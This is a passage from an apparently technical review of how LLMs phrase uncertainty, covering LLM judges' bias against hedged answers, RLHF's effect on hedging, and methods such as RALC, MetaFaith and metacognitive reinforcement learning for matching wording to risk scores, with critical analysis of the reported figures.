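An LLM judge can also answer specific questions about a summary. Sheth, Jonke and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition*, had an LLM write 30 questions for this purpose, six of them under the heading "Certainty Calibration". These ask whether the summary:

- presents a tentative claim as certain
- adds more confidence or precision than the source supports, for example with "proves"
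- reports probabilities and frequencies accurately
- leaves out hedges such as "may" or "suggests"
- attributes claims to the same people, studies or evidence as the source
- turns a hypothesis or preliminary finding into an established fact

The judge answers each question with a score from 1 to 10. A program averages the scores within each of the five groups of questions, and a small neural network, trained on human verdicts about English texts, uses these averages to classify the summary as faithful or unfaithful. With Qwen3-235B as the judge, this method reached an average balanced accuracy of 74.9% in eight other languages, compared with 70.1% when the same judge was asked for a direct verdict. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on faithful and unfaithful summaries, so guessing gives 50%.

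These figures are for faithfulness overall, and Sheth and colleagues don't report how well the certainty questions detect changes in certainty. The separate average for these questions is also hard to interpret, because a high score is bad for four of them and good for the other two. If the judge takes the questions literally, a perfect summary averages 4 (four 1s and two 10s) and the worst possible summary averages 7, so the average uses only a third of the scale. A developer who wants a certainty score would do better to reverse the scale for those four questions or look at the six answers separately.

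The list also focuses on overstatement. Only the question about probabilities would clearly catch a summary that weakens "almost certainly" to "possibly", and such a summary could lead a doctor to ignore a reliable warning. A checklist for explanations of risk scores could easily include one question about overstatement and another about understatement, such as whether the text makes the event sound less likely than the reported 80%.

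### How hedges mislead LLM judges

LLM judges are convenient for all of these checks, but they make mistakes with the hedging language that the checks need to measure. When Du and colleagues asked LLMs to assign hedges to the five levels, the LLMs were moderately accurate but often confused neighbouring levels. A judge that can't separate "possible" from "probable" will miss many wording errors of 10 or 20 points. Some of the confusion may come from debatable entries in the list, such as "concern for".

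Hedges can also change whether a judge accepts an answer as correct. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) describes an experiment in which five LLM judges compared answers with a reference answer. The researchers added phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" to some answers without changing their content. The table shows how often the judges accepted correct answers, all originally written by GPT-4.

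| Judge | Without a hedge, % | With a hedge, % |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0 | 47.8 |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8 | 91.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5 | 88.5 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 73.7 |

In a smaller test on 100 questions, people's accuracy was almost the same without hedges (87.3%) as with them (87.0%). Special prompts made the judges more robust but didn't solve the problem. All five judges are now old, and larger models were generally less affected, so current models may do better. But GPT-4o was one of the strongest models at the time, so its result is still a reason to test a judge before relying on it.

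This bias can make hedges look more informative than they are. Suppose an LLM hedges at random, and 84% of its answers are right with or without a hedge. If GPT-4o marked them with the error rates from this experiment, it would accept about 81% of the unhedged answers and 64% of the hedged ones. A comparison of phrases with outcomes would suggest that hedged answers are 17 percentage points less reliable, although both kinds are equally reliable. This problem doesn't arise when the outcome comes from a hospital record. When the upstream model is an LLM that writes its own answers, the judge should mark each answer before anyone adds a hedge.

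The bias also affects comparisons between whole systems. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, GPT-4o's answers beat those of GPT-3.5 Turbo 59% of the time. After the researchers added hedges, GPT-4o's answers won only 23% of the time. A developer who uses a judge like this to choose between two prompts for an explaining LLM could pick the one that hides more uncertainty. The developer can test for this beforehand by removing the hedges from explanations whose wording fits the upstream score and checking whether the judge prefers the overconfident versions.

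## Methods that make the wording follow a given confidence score

Developers also use automatic judges to train LLMs, so using a judge that gives hedged answers lower scores could train an LLM to stop hedging. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a *reward model* learns to predict which answer they prefer. Developers then train the LLM to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

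### Why the wording drifts

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that a reward model scored plain statements 4.03 on average, but statements with words that add certainty only 0.82. Human raters were biased against words that weaken a claim, but they did not favour words that add certainty either, which were slightly more common in the answers they rejected than in those they chose. LLMs trained with RLHF used more strengthening words than weakening ones, while LLMs without it did the opposite. This may only mean that weakening words had become rare. If so, RLHF would lead to plain statements rather than emphatic ones, which Yona and colleagues also saw with ordinary prompts.

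The same bias applies to confidence stated as a number. Every reward model tested in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) scored answers higher when their stated confidence was high, though by varying amounts.

This is fairly good evidence that RLHF discourages hedging, at least in models from 2024 and earlier, but RLHF may not be the main reason wording and confidence don't match. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, after each stage of training. The model's faithfulness score, the measure from the previous section, was 0.40 before preference training, 0.40 after it, and 0.38 after a final stage of reinforcement learning. Most of the mismatch in this model therefore existed before preference training.

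Another proposed cause is the human text that LLMs learn from. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, people use "possible" for probabilities from 17% to 89%. They also hedge to be polite to a manager and strengthen claims to be persuasive, so a hedge often reflects the social situation rather than the speaker's confidence. An LLM that imitates such text would learn only a loose link between words and probabilities. The review also found that the hedging of five commercial LLMs varied with the subject and the conversation, which fits this explanation. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for RLHF because it doesn't include an experiment that changes the training text and measures the effect on wording.

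All of these studies concern LLMs' own answers, and nobody seems to have tested how RLHF affects descriptions of another model's score.

### Choosing the phrase in code

The simplest remedy takes the choice of words away from the LLM:

1. A program looks up the upstream score in a table and finds the matching phrase.
2. It puts the phrase in a finished sentence, such as "Appendicitis is likely (about 70%)".
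3. The LLM writes the rest of the explanation around that sentence.
4. The program checks that the sentence is still there, unchanged.

The phrase then always matches the table, but it may still differ from the score because a table has a limited number of phrases. Suppose the program picks whichever of the eight survey phrases listed in the second section has the median closest to the score. If the scores are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the phrase's median differs from the score by about 4.5 points on average. The largest difference is 15 points, at a score of 35%, halfway between "unlikely" (20%) and "about even" (50%).

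This table can also make small differences in the score look large. Two patients with scores of 79% and 81% would seem to have quite different risks, because 79% becomes "likely", which people read as 70%, and 81% becomes "highly likely", which they read as 90%.

Printing the number beside the phrase solves both problems. It should also help readers whose understanding of "likely" differs from the survey median. Studies cited in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* found that people tend to prefer expressing uncertainty in words but receiving it in numbers. But people treat round numbers as approximate and read a number like 52 as precise, so "81.4%" would suggest more precision than most risk models have. "About 80%" is safer, ideally with an interval if the upstream model provides one. Readers who are bad with numbers may still misunderstand even a rounded number.

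The rest of the text can also contradict the fixed sentence. After "Appendicitis is likely (about 70%)", an LLM might write that the ultrasound "leaves little doubt". The program in step 4 would not detect this, so the developer also needs to check the whole explanation, for example by changing only the score and seeing whether the other sentences still fit. The developer might reduce the problem by telling the LLM to describe only the patient's data and leave all statements about certainty to the program.

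The table also passes on any error in the score itself.

### Retrieving phrases and rewriting the text

Other methods let an LLM write the hedge but give it more guidance. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* describes an early example from 2022, in which Mielke and colleagues trained a separate model to predict whether an LLM's answer was right. They converted the prediction into control codes that steered how confident the answer sounded. The confidence estimate therefore came from outside the LLM that wrote the answer, as it does when an LLM explains a risk score.

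Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, developed a more detailed version of this idea, called RALC. It has four steps:

1. Estimate the confidence in an answer and represent it as a Beta curve. The source can be the wording of the answer, the probabilities of its words, or the share of 20 repeated answers that agree.
2. Correct the mean of the curve using past results.
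3. Search a list of hedges for the five that best match the corrected curve.
4. Give the answer and these five hedges to an LLM, which rewrites the answer to match.

The correction in the second step is called Platt scaling. If μ is the original mean, the corrected mean is

$$\mu' = \sigma\big(w \cdot \text{logit}(\mu) + b\big)$$

The logit turns a probability into log-odds, and σ turns the result back into a probability. The program fits w and b so that the corrected values best predict which answers were right. For example, with the invented values w = 0.5 and b = −0.5, a confidence of 90% becomes about 65%. This step reduces upstream error, and the last two steps reduce wording error.

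Yeh and colleagues tested RALC on five open models, fitting the correction on 30% of the questions and testing it on the rest. The table shows average results across the models for the best source of confidence, agreement between repeated answers. The figures concern the wording, not the underlying scores.

| | Exam questions (MMLU) | Reading comprehension (SQuAD 2.0) | Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) |
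|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, original answers | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| ECE, with a prompt to hedge when unsure | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| ECE, RALC | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| AUROC, original answers | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| AUROC, RALC | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.66 |

RALC reduced the calibration error by about half, far more than a simple prompt did. The paper also reports improvements of up to 66% in "faithfulness", but this measure compares the wording with whether the answer was right, not with the reported confidence.

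RALC's wording was better calibrated but still separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly, as measured by AUROC. The main limit was the confidence score, whose own AUROC was about 0.65.

The wording followed the corrected score closely, with a rank correlation above 0.9 for all three sources of confidence. The correlation was markedly lower when Yeh and colleagues gave the rewriting LLM the parameters of the Beta curve instead of the list of hedges. Exact statistics didn't help in the nine-model experiment in the third section either. Together, these results suggest that LLMs do better with suitable phrases to choose from than with more numbers.

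However, the correlation of 0.9 is probably somewhat too high, because the same three small LLMs rated both the hedges in the list and the finished answers. Any mistake they made about a phrase would therefore count as correct. Their ratings correlated at 0.85 with human ratings, but their prompt included reference values from the same human study.

RALC needs fewer changes than the other learned methods to explain an upstream model. The upstream score replaces the first step, and past outcomes from the same hospital provide the data for the second. The list of hedges would need more work because its phrases describe confidence in an answer. For a 10% risk of appendicitis, the list might produce "my random guess is that the child has appendicitis" instead of "appendicitis is unlikely".

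The method also treats two kinds of spread as interchangeable. The curve for a hedge is wide when raters disagree about what it means, while the curve for a forecast is wide when the model's estimates vary. Matching them could pair an imprecise forecast with an ambiguous phrase, which wouldn't tell the reader that the forecast was imprecise. Stating the forecast's interval in a separate sentence would be clearer.

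RALC also helped when Yeh and colleagues fitted the correction on one set of questions and used it on another. A correction fitted on the exam questions reduced the wording's ECE by 31% on reading comprehension and 34% on common misconceptions, while corrections fitted on those sets themselves reduced it by 59% and 45%. The original answers were overconfident on all three sets, which explains why the corrections transferred. A correction fitted in a hospital where a score is too high would make the score worse in a hospital where it is already too low.

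### Methods that follow the LLM's own confidence

Most research has tried to match an LLM's wording to its own confidence, usually measured by how often its repeated answers agree. To use these methods to explain another model's uncertainty, a developer would have to replace that measure with the other model's confidence score.

#### MetaFaith

MetaFaith changes only the prompt. GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes a system instruction that describes the prompted model as very good at judging its own certainty and gives examples of hedges. Liu, Yona and colleagues tested such instructions on 14 models and ten sets of questions. They raised a model's average faithfulness score by up to 0.30, and the largest relative gain was 61%.

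These gains are large, but the resulting scores are still modest. In a detailed comparison of four models, the best result was GPT-4o-mini's improvement from 0.57 with a simple hedging prompt to 0.75 on one set of trivia questions. As the previous section explained, a model that described every answer as equally likely to be right or wrong would also score 0.75. The improvement could therefore come partly from more hedging in general, and the score can't separate that from hedging the answers that warrant it.

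Liu, Yona and colleagues also tested the instructions without the description of self-judgment. GPT-4o-mini then scored 0.68 to 0.69, so most of the gain remained. Across the four models, half to slightly more than three-quarters of the improvement remained. The description seems to be a useful addition to instructions that already work fairly well, although the researchers call it crucial.

That helps when an LLM explains another model's uncertainty, because the examples of hedges are the easiest part to reuse. Asking the LLM to reflect on its own certainty might even do harm, since it could mix its own opinion of the patient with the upstream model's score. The instruction would have to tell it to use only the score in the prompt.

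The paper also claims that some methods for matching confidence to accuracy make the wording less faithful. With two such methods, scores fell from 0.51–0.62 to 0.10–0.29. This drop is suspicious because even the worst possible wording scores about 0.25 if a model's answers cover all levels of confidence equally, since an answer with 50% confidence can't be off by more than 50 points. Most of the reduced scores were below 0.25, so gaps in the range of confidence levels probably distorted them.

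#### Faithful uncertainty tuning

Faithful uncertainty tuning, the method in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, trains the LLM on its own answers after adding hedges that match its confidence. The training doesn't require labels showing which answers are right. The paper reports large gains in faithfulness on question answering, with no loss of accuracy, for every set of hedges it used, but leaves longer texts to future work.

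A developer could build similar training examples for explanations by pairing an upstream score with a target text that contains the matching phrase. If the LLM only learns to reproduce a table of phrases, though, looking up the phrase in code takes less work and is more reliable. Training would be more useful for making the rest of the explanation agree with the phrase.

#### Reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback

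*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) splits the problem into two stages. In the first, the LLM learns to attach a confidence number to each sentence of its answer. In the second, a program finds hedges for each number, and another LLM, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rewrites the text to include them.

The first stage generates several answers to each question and reinforces the better ones. One reward, f, measures whether the stated numbers match the agreement between repeated answers. The sum of the other rewards, o, covers accuracy, calibration and format. The LLM also predicts what share of its numbers will match, and the method compares this prediction with the actual share:

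$$Z = 1 - (\text{predicted share} - \text{actual share})^2$$

If an answer has an above-average f, the strength with which training reinforces it is

$$A = (o - \bar{o}) + (1 + Z)(f - \bar{f})$$

where the bars denote averages over the answers to the same question. For other answers, the factor 1 + Z is left out. Good answers therefore count for more when the LLM also judged them correctly.

That judgment has less effect than it seems to. If the LLM predicts a share of 0.9 and the actual share is 0.5, Z is 0.84, and the factor drops only from 2 to 1.84. Some of the benefit may come simply from giving good answers almost twice the weight.

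The table shows average faithfulness over ten sets of questions, with the percentage of correct answers in brackets. The trained versions learned from only one of the ten sets.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 (31%) | 0.54 (55%) |
| MetaFaith prompt | 0.67 (28%) | 0.63 (51%) |
| Faithful uncertainty tuning | 0.66 (31%) | 0.67 (38%) |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, numbers | 0.77 (40%) | 0.51 (59%) |
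| With metacognitive feedback, numbers | 0.84 (41%) | 0.83 (57%) |
| With metacognitive feedback, words | 0.82 (41%) | 0.83 (57%) |

The new method did best, scoring at least 0.80 on every set. It was also the only method to beat the toss-up score of 0.75 with both models, assuming the paper's revised score still weights all confidence levels equally. Even GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompted with MetaFaith, reached only 0.61 and 0.70.

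The original Llama's scores on all ten sets are identical to those *MetaFaith* reported for its best simple prompts using the older version of the measure, so they may not be fully comparable with the rest of the column. The claimed advantage of up to 63% over ordinary reinforcement learning comes from Qwen, where ordinary training made faithfulness slightly worse. For Llama, the advantage was 9%.

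In tests by Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, the tuned Qwen scored 0.57 on test questions from the dataset it was trained on and higher on eight of the other nine datasets. These results don't clearly support their claim that faithful uncertainty tuning works mainly on questions like those used in training. A more serious problem is that Qwen's accuracy fell from 55% to 38% after tuning.

For explanations, the second stage matters most, because the upstream model already supplies the number. Turning numbers into words changed the scores on individual sets by up to 0.06 but barely changed the averages. This suggests that an LLM can follow a score well when a program supplies suitable hedges for it, as in RALC. In a separate test of variety, naturalness and helpfulness, people overwhelmingly preferred the resulting hedges to those from faithful uncertainty tuning. These ratings don't show whether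 people took the right probability from the hedges.

An LLM trained to express its own confidence may not be able to describe another model's. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B to state how likely their answers were to be right. On school mathematics, GPT-4.1-mini's ECE fell from 0.75 to 0.04. Gains were smaller in medicine and law, which the training had not covered. But the training didn't reliably help the models decide which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly. If the skill doesn't carry over between two such similar tasks, it may not carry over to explaining a risk score either. Training on both confidence tasks together worked better, so a developer could include explanations of upstream scores in the training.

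### Whether an LLM's phrases keep their meaning

An LLM could use "likely" differently from most people and still be informative if it always used the word for the same level of confidence. A hospital, for example, could then measure the confidence level that each phrase corresponds to and print a key for readers.

In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. For each model and set, they averaged the model's confidence in the sentences that contained a given phrase, then measured how far that average was from its confidence in new sentences with the same phrase. Depending on the model, the typical error was 8 to 16 points on new questions from the same set and 12 to 29 points on other sets.

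For Qwen3-32B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, confidence was consistently higher for flat statements than for hedged ones, but the hedges themselves did not have a stable order. When the researchers counted the absence of a hedge as one of the phrases, the rank correlation between sets was 0.88 for Qwen3-32B and 0.86 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. When they left it out, the correlations fell to 0.27 and 0.39. Qwen3-1.7B was an exception, with a correlation of about 0.78 either way.

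Some of the change between sets may not reflect a change in meaning, though a printed key would mislead readers either way. Suppose an LLM always writes "likely" when its confidence is between 60% and 90%. Within that range, its confidence might be mostly close to 90% on easy questions and close to 60% on hard ones, so the average would change even though the rule stayed the same. Phrases tended to have higher average confidence on sets where the model was more accurate, which is consistent with this explanation.

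The test used each model's own confidence, but a hospital could repeat it with upstream scores by averaging the scores behind each phrase, separately for each department. If "likely" stood for an average of 85% in the emergency department and 65% in the heart clinic, a single key would be wrong in at least one of them. The hospital would then need a key for each department or a fixed table in code.
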